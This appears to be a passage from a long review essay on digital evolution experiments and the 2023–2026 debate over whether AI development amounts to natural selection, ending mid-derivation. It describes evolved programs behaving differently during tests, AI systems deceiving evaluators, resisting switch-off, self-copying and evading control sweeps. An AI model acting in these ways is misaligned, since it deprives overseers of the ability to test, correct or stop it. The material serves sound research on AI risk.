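Ray and the designers of Avida wrote the first self-copying program themselves. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program that could rewrite itself, and cut it in half again. There was no reward and no built-in command to reproduce.

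Self-copying programs took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Only three of 1,000 shorter runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds, so the copiers were rarely present from the start. In similar experiments with the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor, several generations of copiers displaced one another. But no copiers arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest copier the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. No copiers arose in a variant of the language either, although it allowed a copier of only 25 bytes.

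The 2024 paper argued that copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on the original paper, revised this explanation in *BFF*. Their detector recognises a copier when it first appears, before it has spread. On average, the system of interacting programs went through about 5 million programs before it produced one. Drawing programs completely at random took 29 million, but only 450,000 if about half of the bytes were valid instructions. Interaction allows a copier to spread, because a program that never meets another has nothing to overwrite, but it is not an especially good way of finding one. The chance of evolution starting by itself therefore depends heavily on the language, and in a suitable one it can start by luck.

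Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added work for the programs to do. They started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes, divided into 32 groups, and gave each group a polynomial to calculate. Before each possible meeting, the system tested a program on three inputs. A program that failed had a 30 per cent chance of going on to meet another program, and one that passed had a chance of

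p = 1 − C × k / 512

where *k* is the average number of steps it took and *C* sets the penalty for slowness. With C = 0.3, a program that took 50 steps had a 97 per cent chance, and one that used all 512 steps allowed had a 70 per cent chance. Passing gave a program more opportunities to copy itself but did not copy it.

Copying and calculation evolved together. The first successful copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying code, and as they spread, the number of groups that could solve their task fell. Later, copiers that needed only a few bytes replaced them and had room left for calculation. The need to solve tasks sped up this change.

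In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently during tests, as Ofria's had. During a test, one of the processor's storage locations held the input number, which was nonzero 15 times out of 16. When programs met each other, it always held zero. Some programs evolved to check that location and, if it was not zero, to stop early or skip their copying code, which saved steps. Unlike Ofria's organisms, they still had to perform the task being tested. The two cases suggest that programs can evolve to exploit any reliable difference between a test and normal conditions, whether or not the result defeats the test's purpose.

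### Why complexity stalls

Digital organisms have so far produced nothing comparable to the evolution of life on Earth from single cells to animals with brains. Researchers call a process that generates new and more complex forms indefinitely "open-ended evolution", though *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that they do not fully agree on a definition. Most artificial systems reach a plateau, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025).

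The smallest program to evolve in Tierra had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger. In Ray's longest runs, where size carried no built-in advantage, programs stayed near 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps, then abruptly grew to between 400 and 800 and stayed there. Two populations died out after their programs had grown even longer. At the usual error rates, a program of 1,000 instructions would make an average of 0.4 to 1 copying errors per offspring, so roughly a third to two-thirds of its offspring would contain at least one error, compared with 3 to 8 per cent of the ancestor's. A lineage therefore needs more accurate copying if its programs are to grow much longer.

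Longer programs were not more complex. Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* examined a Tierra run of 6 billion instructions and estimated how much of each program mattered to its behaviour. In the 80-instruction ancestor, 62 instructions could not change without altering how the program behaved towards others. In a 397-instruction program that appeared more than halfway through the run, only 28 instructions mattered in this way, so most of its extra length was padding. Standish reports the common view that organisms in Tierra and Avida quickly exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. Ray later turned to the Internet for a richer environment, but he had not achieved growing complexity there by the time of Standish's paper.

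The 2026 experiment with polynomials also ran into limits. Groups that exchanged no programs solved nothing harder than straight-line formulas. Occasional exchange let solutions to easy tasks become starting points for harder ones, but Cicala and colleagues still found a ceiling, which they attributed partly to the 32-byte limit and partly to the programs' inability to work on a task together. When they built in exact copying instead of leaving programs to evolve it, populations solved more of the hard tasks. Evolving everything from scratch may be instructive, but it is an inefficient way to produce useful software.

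Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, report an apparent exception. In their models, a mathematical function assigns an essentially arbitrary score to a pattern of any size, and higher-scoring patterns replace lower-scoring ones. There are always more large patterns than small ones, so a larger pattern with a better score is nearly always available. Their first model had limited growth and another showed no meaningful adaptation, but two later versions grew without apparent bound. However, they measure complexity by the size of the copying patterns, and Standish's results show that size can be misleading.

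*TerraLingua* (2026) attributes the frequent stalling of digital evolution to simple environments, which leave little room for one adaptation to build on another. This fits Tierra, where programs could do little except copy themselves and exploit other self-copying programs. If simple environments are the main reason, the stalling gives little reassurance about self-copying programs that could act in the human world, where there is far more to exploit.

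## The "evolvable AI" dispute: bred by people or left to natural selection

Tierra's parasites evolved among programs that copied themselves, whereas companies build commercial AI systems, customers choose between them, and developers base the next versions on the ones that did well. Since 2023 a small group of philosophers, biologists and AI researchers has been arguing about whether this process is natural selection, and whether it will produce AI systems that act against human interests.

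### Competition between developers as natural selection

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety answered yes to both questions in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument has two steps.

Hendrycks first argues that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection. AI systems vary, because armies, banks and hobbyists want different things from them. Some spread more than others. New systems also resemble old ones, which is all that inheritance requires. Even a company that trains a model from scratch reuses the designs and data that worked last time. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers, whose designs can spread even though browsers don't reproduce. Chrome gained users because of its features while Internet Explorer lost them, and Microsoft eventually replaced Explorer with a browser that uses the same underlying technology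 as Chrome.

The second step is that selection tends to favour selfishness, by which Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law. It may rarely do so, but it does better whenever breaking the law is profitable and goes unnoticed, so other companies copy it. Similarly, a firm is more likely to keep an AI system that has become so entangled in its daily work that switching it off would be inconvenient than one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks thinks a careful developer cannot prevent this by building a harmless system, because less careful developers will build systems that outcompete it.

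Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that an AI that takes over somebody's job counts as selfish even if it has no idea what a human is. This makes his conclusion easier to accept but less frightening. He also notes in an appendix that selfishness in his sense does not always involve self-preservation or the pursuit of power, since either can lower an agent's fitness.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and nobody could read its reasoning in the same way. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. Developers did give up transparency for performance, as Hendrycks says, but a single developer with no rivals might have done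 the same, and a system that is hard to understand is not necessarily selfish.

Hendrycks argues that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". One could object that people do the selecting, as they do with cattle, but he considers their choice mostly nominal. He reasons that a company picks whatever keeps it in business, and one that picks a safer but weaker system loses to one that does not. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection.

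### Darwinian spaces and domesticated animals

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that distinction matters more than anything else in the argument. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), they accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. He uses a minimal definition, which includes poodle breeding, to establish that selection occurs, and then predicts the traits that selection produces when nobody directs it.

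A short calculation bears them out. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general description of how selection changes the average of a trait. If copies inherit the trait exactly, it reads

change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies each system leaves, w̄ is the average of *w*, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Let half of all systems be hard to switch off (z = 1) and half easy (z = 0). If firms make on average 1.1 copies of each hard one and 1.0 of each easy one, then

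Cov(w, z) = 0.55 − 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

change in average = 0.025 / 1.05 ≈ 0.024

and the hard ones rise from 50 to about 52.4 per cent in one round. If firms prefer systems they can switch off, the two copying rates change places, the covariance becomes −0.025, and the hard ones fall to about 47.6 per cent. The equation holds in both cases. It cannot tell anyone which traits will win without a separate account of what the selectors want.

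Boudry and Friederich take that account from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as a matter of degree. In his "Darwinian spaces", a population has a position along several dimensions, and it can be a textbook case of natural selection or a marginal one. AI development lies far from the textbook case in at least four respects:

- Variation comes largely from deliberate changes instead of random copying errors.
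- Developers borrow from competitors, so lines of descent tangle, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents.
- A new system can be a wholesale redesign, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps.
- Intelligent agents with some foresight choose which systems continue.

The borrowing and the redesigns support the argument less than they seem to. Bacteria also borrow genes from quite different lineages, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that they acquire resistance to antibiotics this way, without waiting for the right mutation. A population can be dangerous even if it is not a typical case of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich themselves give most weight to who does the choosing.

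This leads them to compare AI systems with domesticated animals. An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. People have bred many kinds of dogs to be meek and obedient, and have often killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked humans. Those dogs evolved under stiff competition to be the opposite of selfish. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. A system that began copying itself without supervision would "go feral".

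Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that nobody has shown why selection by people should produce selfish, power-seeking systems that no one asked for.

### Do markets select for safety?

Hendrycks had already argued in his paper that competition prevents the breeders from being selective. Boudry and Friederich respond that two industries, aviation and nuclear power, became safer under competition. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also grew safer, although early critics had expected rival suppliers to compromise on safety.

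These examples show that competition can reward safety when the danger is visible and falls on the buyer, or when regulators and courts make the seller pay. Airline passengers are themselves killed in a crash, whereas a company whose AI agent quietly misleads regulators may profit while somebody else is harmed. So the comparison supports Boudry and Friederich only to the extent that law and liability cover the harms that customers would not notice or mind.

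Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences. Regulators can list the ways a reactor might fail, but AI has too many uses for them to do the same. Engineers also do not understand in detail how their AI systems work. Boudry and Friederich reply that for most of history breeders did not understand how breeding worked either, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes as a result, but their selection was never blind in the sense that favours selfishness.

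The harder problem is that an AI system might notice which traits its selectors want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich find this argument close to circular, because a system with selfish motives to hide must already be selfish. That seems right about scheming, but breeding can go wrong without it. The evolved sorting program that passed its test by returning an empty list had no motives. Boudry and Friederich would say that such a failure, however harmful, is not the gradual growth of selfishness that Hendrycks predicts. His prediction requires each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers ever responding effectively, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

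### Why breeding might not stay under control

*Evolvable AI*, published in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026, argues that the domestication analogy gives false reassurance. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry, who co-wrote the book that made "major transitions" a standard term in biology. The paper covers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control what reproduces. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and people's control erodes. The three scientists expect the ecosystem scenario to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as it did even in very simple programs such as Tierra's.

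So far this matches Boudry and Friederich's contrast between domesticated and feral AI. The *PNAS* paper differs in arguing that a breeder scenario can turn into an ecosystem scenario, and that this could happen long before AI matches human intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, gives the example of rabies, a virus that manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having any intelligence. Similarly, a self-copying system would not need to hate people to harm them. If it used the same resources as people and copied itself efficiently, it would sooner or later take some that they needed.

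One reason to expect the slide is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which the authors, quoted by Boudry, describe as "closing the very gap that enables human control". Breeding cows for milk, by contrast, does not make them better at escaping.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies with the example of chess programs. Programmers have improved them for decades, and they now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. He concludes that ability does not bring a desire to dominate, and that somebody would have to program that desire in or let blind selection produce it over thousands of generations. The example shows that skill and ambition are separate, but a chess program has no information about anything except chess. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to build systems that understand what they are and how people train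 them, because such systems will be more useful. That understanding helps a system evade human control if it ever has a reason to, and the argument in the *PNAS* paper requires only that.

Their second reason is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Imagine that people try to clear a self-copying program off the internet. Each sweep deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half the copies of an evasive variant, which starts as one copy in 10,000. All survivors then multiply at the same rate until the next sweep. Each sweep multiplies the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies by

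0.50 / 0.01 = 50

so the ratio rises from about 0.0001 to 0.005, then 0.25, then 12.5. After three sweeps the evasive variant makes up about 93 per cent of the population. If each sweep deleted only 60 per cent of the ordinary copies, the ratio would grow by a factor of 1.25 each time, and the same change would take about 53 sweeps. Stricter control therefore selects more strongly for evasion, provided that something survives it.

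Strict control need not backfire, because an evasive variant has to exist before selection can favour it, and small populations produce fewer variants. If one copy in a million is evasive, a population that defenders hold to 1,000 copies will need about 1,000 generations to produce one. The antibiotic comparison therefore supports acting early and thoroughly rather than leaving the program alone. It applies fully only to things that copy themselves, which is why Ofria saw evasion evolve among his digital organisms when he tried to cull the fast copiers.

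The third reason is speed. Bacteria must wait for a helpful mutation to arise by chance, but an AI system could pass on what it had learned, much as Farmer and Belin imagined, and could improve its successors by design. Open Forum describes how a language model might work out which function it needs in order to spread, then find code for it online and incorporate it. A population that small could therefore produce an evasive variant far sooner than the calculation implies.

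The two sides draw opposite conclusions from this last point. Boudry and Friederich argue that foresight makes evolution less blind, so an AI that redesigned itself would be even further from natural selection than a breeder's dog. The *PNAS* paper argues that foresight makes evolution faster and harder to contain. These claims are compatible, but it matters to people whose foresight it is, because an AI directing its own evolution would be free of both blind selection and human control.

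The *PNAS* paper also suggests that evolvable AI could become a new major transition in evolution. Open Forum's commentary questions whether the evidence supports this yet. AI systems are growing more complex, and teams of agents are blurring what counts as a single AI, but such changes also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

### One ecology or many breeders

Boudry first responded in essays, including *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), and then condensed his case into a letter to *PNAS*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry*, which the journal published in July 2026.

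Much of the disagreement concerns AI that no single company controls. The *PNAS* authors had complained that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anybody can copy the model, alter it and pass it on. The developer may have selected for docility, but a social media platform may then select for the ability to keep users hooked, and criminals for skill at attack. The authors think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

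Boudry answers that domestication has nearly always had many breeders. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without any plan, and often without realising it. Dogs diverged into many types because their breeders wanted different things. He expects that AI systems, which are also selected by a variety of people, will be less likely to all converge on one selfish type. Criminals who breed AI for attack are still breeders, and the harm they do comes from human purposes, as it does when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive.

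Boudry is right that having many selectors is not the same as having none. But breeders' varied preferences prevent convergence only on traits they disagree about. If a spam operation, a bank and a games company all tend to keep systems that are hard to remove, that trait spreads across all three. Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, either. On Boudry's own account, it can be as dangerous as its breeder wants, and it becomes feral only when copying no longer requires a person.

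### Testing from the outside, and whether AI deceives

The reply stresses that breeding can fail even while people keep control. As AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by outward behaviour, which biologists call the phenotype, and such testing can miss rare disasters. The arithmetic is discouraging. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks and testers try it on 10,000, the chance that they see no failure is

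(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

Customers who then give it 10 million tasks will see about 100 failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this kind of testing carries risk but says it was normal in all breeding until recently, since nobody who bred dogs knew any genetics. He is right about the history, but the comparison is less reassuring because a badly bred AI system with access to a power grid could do more harm than a badly bred dog.

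Boudry also disagrees with the *PNAS* paper about deception. The paper says that AI systems already deceive, and that hidden triggers for bad behaviour survive ordinary safety training. Boudry thinks this is mostly storytelling. Language models learn from human writing, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI produces what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare its love in a romance. He counts something as real deception only if it benefits the deceiver. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't intend to deceive, but its genes spread because the pattern fools birds. He sees no such feedback in language models, because fooling people doesn't lead to more copies of a model. If anything, it leads to fewer, because developers retrain models that get caught.

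In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that the origin of deception does not matter. Deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and a system with leverage may gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variations.

Each side has a point about a different question. Boudry is right that misleading output is not evidence that selection has already produced selfish AI. That would require deceptive systems to leave more descendants than honest ones because they deceive. But anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it will keep behaving as it did in testing, and a model that only imitates deception can mislead them as much as one that gains from it. Boudry's claim that deceptive models are copied less also holds only when developers detect the deception. If retraining removes obvious deception and leaves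 subtle deception, the feedback he says is missing has started to appear, though it still depends on human decisions.

### Computer viruses as a precedent

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, through an accident or malice, and he agrees that they would be hard to eradicate, but he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. In a further comment, he calls computer viruses a natural experiment that has run since the 1980s on what are now billions of machines. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but they have not taken over the internet, because defenders adapt. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that obedient AI systems could hunt down feral ones.

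Computer viruses are a weaker precedent than they seem. Boudry and Friederich themselves class most of them as a marginal case of natural selection, because their only source of new variation is their programmers. A virus that scrambles its code to evade a scanner still does what its author designed it to do. Human defenders have kept up with human attackers through forty years of antivirus software, but that is little evidence that they could keep up with software that improves as it spreads. Bacteria do evolve, and Boudry's expectation holds up better for them, since antibiotic resistance has done harm without destroying medicine.

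Parasites are limited evidence for a similar reason. Evolution can favor parasites that spare a host they need, but a self-copying AI might need people only at first, to keep the electricity on. Boudry admits in a footnote that humans drove several large animals to extinction, and answers that feral AI would face domesticated AI of comparable intelligence. This may well be right, but it assumes that the defenders' systems are at least as capable and stay on the defenders' side.

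A reader of his essay added a point in his favour. Feral dogs differ from wolves because they descend from animals that people bred, and they still wag their tails. An AI that escaped today would likewise start with the habits its developers had given it. Natural selection would take time to remove those habits, though it is unclear how long, because that depends on how quickly the copies vary.

### The "Wuhan moment"

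In their first paper, the *PNAS* authors asked whether the world was getting closer to "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the lineage of the COVID-19 virus had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have always controlled AI. The authors replied that he had misread them. They agreed that the virus evolved in the wild and that AI may be taking only its first steps. They meant that scientists already knew every conceivable route for a new disease to reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have narrowed those routes.

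Boudry doubts this too. Many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic, and a ban on markets selling exotic animals would have lowered the risk without removing it. He expects feral AI to be just as hard to foresee in detail. His argument on this point is the stronger one, but it does little for his wider case, because if nobody can predict which self-copying systems will cause trouble, there is more reason to stop all of them from escaping.

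The comparison was not good evidence about timing. The authors have better evidence from two experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, either without an explicit instruction or by breaking into other machines. They concede that this ability did not arise through evolution, but it removes one of the obstacles to an ecosystem scenario, and Boudry's follow-up essay does not discuss it.

### How much precaution

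The reply opens with the precautionary principle, as governments adopted it at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further, arguing that because some experts think AI could bring about the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

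Boudry objects that this counts the risks of a technology and ignores the harm of doing without it. He blames such reasoning for the opposition to nuclear power that kept people breathing fossil-fuel smoke, and for the bans on Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Several countries also suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He grants that a special rule for catastrophes may be reasonable, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a long-standing critic of the principle who allows for one.

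The Rio wording is more modest than either side's use of it, because it refers to *cost-effective* measures and so already takes the costs of precaution into account. Despite the dispute, Boudry endorses the *PNAS* paper's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, because he thinks a few million generations of competition and selection could make them dangerous. The paper also calls for keeping the reproduction of AI systems under central human control that is "absolute and complete". That could end freely copied models and everything people do with them, so the case for such control depends heavily on whether only the worst case counts.

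### What would divide the two sides

Boudry and the *PNAS* authors now agree on more than the tone of their letters suggests. Both accept that natural selection does not need DNA, that selection without human control would tend to produce selfish systems, that people should not let AI evolve in that way, and that trying to stamp out such AI afterwards would select for resistance. Boudry thinks present techniques are nowhere near uncontrolled evolution, while the *PNAS* authors think they are approaching it. They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an evolving AI agent. The *PNAS* authors see its self-rewriting agents as a step towards an ecosystem, and Boudry replies that people still set the tests that decide which agents have offspring.

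Observation could distinguish AI bred by people from AI left to natural selection. In a third letter to *PNAS*, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) proposed that regulators ask whether each AI deployment "can become a lineage" in practice. Regulators would check whether the system can start new copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in those copies, whether anything alters them, whether some variants do better, and whether the system can reach outside resources such as rented computers. Breeding programs already have inheritance, variation and selection, so the signs of natural selection would be copying that no person approves and access to the resources needed to continue it.

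If investigators found a population like that in the wild, and its evasive variants were becoming more common with each generation, Boudry could no longer call AI domesticated. If AI agents spent years gaining the ability to copy themselves and no such population appeared, the urgency of the *PNAS* paper would look misplaced. One escaped agent would not settle the dispute, because it would not yet have produced a lineage.

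Hendrycks's claim needs a different test, since he holds that selection is already at work inside the market, with people approving every copy. The test would look for a trend across the models that companies choose to release. If successive generations became harder to correct or switch off despite developers' continued efforts to reverse this, and the most resistant models still won the most customers, the breeders would have only nominal control. Boudry cites the opposite trend, towards better scores on alignment tests, which supports his view to the extent that the tests predict how models behave when nobody is testing them.

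## Mathematical models of how AI systems would evolve

Hendrycks and his critics argued, mostly without mathematics, about which traits selection would favour in AI systems. Three papers from 2026 model parts of that argument mathematically. They address whether AI systems that design their own successors must get better, whether selection could favour AI that helps people, and how quickly such systems could adapt. Nobody has fitted any of these models to data, so their numbers illustrate mechanisms and are not forecasts. The models do make it easier to see which assumptions each conclusion needs.

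### The other half of the Price equation

The short form of the Price equation, used above to test Hendrycks's argument, assumes that copies inherit a trait exactly. The full equation drops that assumption:

change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

As before, *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies a parent leaves, and w̄ is the average of *w*. Δz is the average trait among a parent's offspring minus the parent's own, and E is the average over all parents. The covariance term measures selection. The last term covers every other source of change, which *Price's equation made clear* groups under the umbrella term "transmission". *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that the equation also applies to learning and culture.

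In the earlier calculation, systems that were hard to switch off rose from 50 to 52.4 per cent of the total because firms copied them slightly more often. Suppose engineers also redesign one in ten of the new hard-to-stop systems so that people can stop them easily. The share is then

0.524 × 0.9 ≈ 0.471

so the trait becomes rarer even though selection favours it. Developers redesign AI systems so heavily that transmission could easily outweigh selection. An argument about selection alone can therefore get even the direction of change wrong.

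If the trait is fitness itself and offspring inherit it exactly, the equation becomes

change in average fitness = Var(w) / w̄

A variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. This is a simple version of the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. *The Price Equation Program* explains that the theorem concerns only the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes and the next generation inherits, so other influences can still lower fitness.

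### Evolution as a one-way tree

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from a case in biology where mutation beats fitness. Random mutations scatter offspring around their parents, and a population's long-run growth per generation is

growth = F × (2 / (2 + v + √(v² + 4v)))^(d/2)

where *F* is the height of a fitness peak, *d* is the number of traits that vary, and *v* is the square of the typical mutation size divided by the width of the peak. Take two traits. A peak of height 4 that is only as wide as a typical mutation (v = 1) gives growth of 1.53. A peak of height 2 that is ten times as wide (v = 0.01) gives 1.81. The lower peak wins because most offspring born on it stay on it. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest".

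Self-designing AI would differ even more from Fisher's case, since a program could design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris, of University College London's Institute of Neurology, therefore replaces the landscape of peaks with an endless tree. Each point on the tree is a program, its branches lead to the successors it might design, and no branch leads back. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, which sets its fitness, but they don't control what it designs. For example, if 100 copies of a program have a fitness of 1.5 and design successor A 80 per cent of the time and B otherwise, the next generation contains 120 copies of A and 30 of B.

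Fitness does not have to rise in this set-up. If each program designs only one successor and each successor is a little worse than its parent, fitness can fall to zero, because there is no better variant for selection to favour. Harris points out that even a capable AI might design a worse successor, since a temporary decline could be a step towards later success.

To track success over many generations, he defines a program's lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the number of descendants that one copy has after *s* generations, the exponent is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as *s* grows. It amounts to the lineage's average growth per generation, compounded. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have 1.2, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.5. After six generations:

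A: 3 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 7.46

B: 1 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.59

B's lineage has just overtaken A's, and it keeps pulling ahead because its exponent is 1.5 and A's is 1.2. A developer who judged the two programs by their own performance would have wrongly kept A, and would also have discarded the harmful mutation that made EQU possible in Avida.

### What locked copies add

Harris then finds a condition under which fitness does rise, which he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only produces further locked copies. If fitness also has a ceiling, the population's average fitness converges to that ceiling.

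If the fitness ceiling is 2 and η = 0.05, at least 5 per cent of even the best unlocked program's offspring are locked, so the unlocked population multiplies by at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 per generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 grows faster and eventually outnumbers both the unlocked population and locked lines with lower fitness. As unlocked programs discover better designs, they produce locked copies of them, and the fittest of these copies take over.

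Under a weaker condition, each program only has some chance of a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees a minimum level of long-run growth, but average fitness can keep fluctuating. A locked copy, by contrast, cannot lose the fitness its ancestors gained. A developer could approximate locking by reserving some computers for unmodified versions of earlier systems.

Locked copies, however, design nothing new. If fitness has a ceiling, they eventually make up almost the whole population, so fitness settles near its maximum largely because self-design has almost stopped. If fitness has no ceiling, a new program can be so fit that it vastly outnumbers every earlier locked line, even if most of its own offspring are useless, and this can happen repeatedly.

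A program with high fitness may not benefit people, either. Harris proves that if a program's average benefit depends smoothly on its fitness and the possible harm is limited, average benefit settles at whatever level goes with maximum fitness. If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, high average fitness does not guarantee that outcome.

### Why both capability and deception could grow

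Harris also considers people who allocate computing power partly by their own judgement, which a program can manipulate. He writes fitness as a sum:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

In one model, a program's fitness is the sum of its capability and its deception. This assumes that a program can have any combination of the two and that successors inherit them independently. Under locking and a fitness ceiling, total fitness converges to its maximum, which requires both capability and deception to reach their maximums. Selection therefore increases both.

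For example, let capability contribute at most 1.0 and deception at most 0.2. A fully capable and honest program leaves 1.0 copies per generation, and an equally capable deceptive one leaves 1.2. If one program in a million starts out deceptive, the two kinds are equally common after

ln 1,000,000 / ln 1.2 ≈ 76 generations

The result depends on deception still adding to fitness after people have caught and punished some of it, and Boudry doubts that it would. Harris's model does not settle whether Boudry is right, but it shows that this net effect on fitness is the quantity to measure. The result also depends on the assumption that deception and useful work are independent. If deceiving people took effort away from useful work, the two might not reach their maximum together.

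Harris tentatively suggests that basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement would remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit the tests. This problem seems more serious than he suggests, since Ofria's organisms evolved to get past a fully automatic test.

Harris also leaves out, among other things, communication between AI systems, strategic behaviour and designs that combine parts of several earlier systems. The last omission is serious because AI developers routinely borrow from one another. His theorems also describe what happens eventually, and people will probably change the rules before then.

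### When selection could favour helping people

In Harris's model, people allocate computing power to AI systems but are unaffected by what those systems do. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) instead models humans and AI as populations that affect each other. Lo and Zhao ask when Butler would be right that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. They conclude that dependence is not enough. If helpful AI makes humanity richer and humanity then supports all AI equally, a lineage that helps is at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. Helping is an advantage only if people favour the lineages that helped.

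The model in *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) rests on an idea about shared risk. In a simple example, copies of an AI agent can either pursue a task or observe a rule of conduct. Only those that pursued the task reproduce in 80 per cent of generations, and only those that observed the rule reproduce in the other 20 per cent. A copy maximises its own chance of reproducing by always pursuing the task, but if every copy does so, the lineage dies out in the first generation in which only copies that observed the rule can reproduce. For the same reason that investors diversify, the lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of its copies pursue the task and 20 per cent observe the rule, although each copy then has only a 68 per cent chance of reproducing (0.8² + 0.2²).

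In the model of coexistence, the shared risk is a failure that hits a whole AI lineage at once, such as a fault in the model all its copies use or a loss of power. An instance is a fixed amount of computing, enough to run one copy of a reference model, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. The symbols are:

- *f*, the aligned share, which is the fraction of a lineage's instances that do something useful for people
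- *c*, the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up by doing so
- *p*, the probability of a shared failure in any generation
- *s*, the probability that people restore an aligned instance after a failure (they restore a self-directed one, which spends everything on its own replication, with probability 1 − s)
- *r* = 2s − 1, the gap between those two probabilities
- *hH*, the number of offspring an instance has if people restore it
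- *hA*, the number it has after a failure through the lineage's own efforts
- *m*, the number a self-directed instance has in a normal generation

On average, an instance then leaves this many offspring:

| | Shared failure | Normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | s × hH + hA | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s) × hH + hA | m |

Growth compounds, so selection favours the lineage with the highest average *logarithm* of growth:

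p × ln[(1 − s)hH + hA + f × r × hH] + (1 − p) × ln[m(1 − cf)]

Raising *f* increases the part that applies after a failure and reduces the part that applies in normal times. At the best value, the gain and the loss from a small increase are equal:

p × r × hH / [(1 − s)hH + hA + f × r × hH] = (1 − p) × c / (1 − cf)

Multiplying out, and using the fact that p + (1 − p) = 1, gives

p × r × hH = (1 − p) × c × [(1 − s)hH + hA] + c × f × r × hH

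Dividing by c × r × hH and rearranging gives the share that selection favours:

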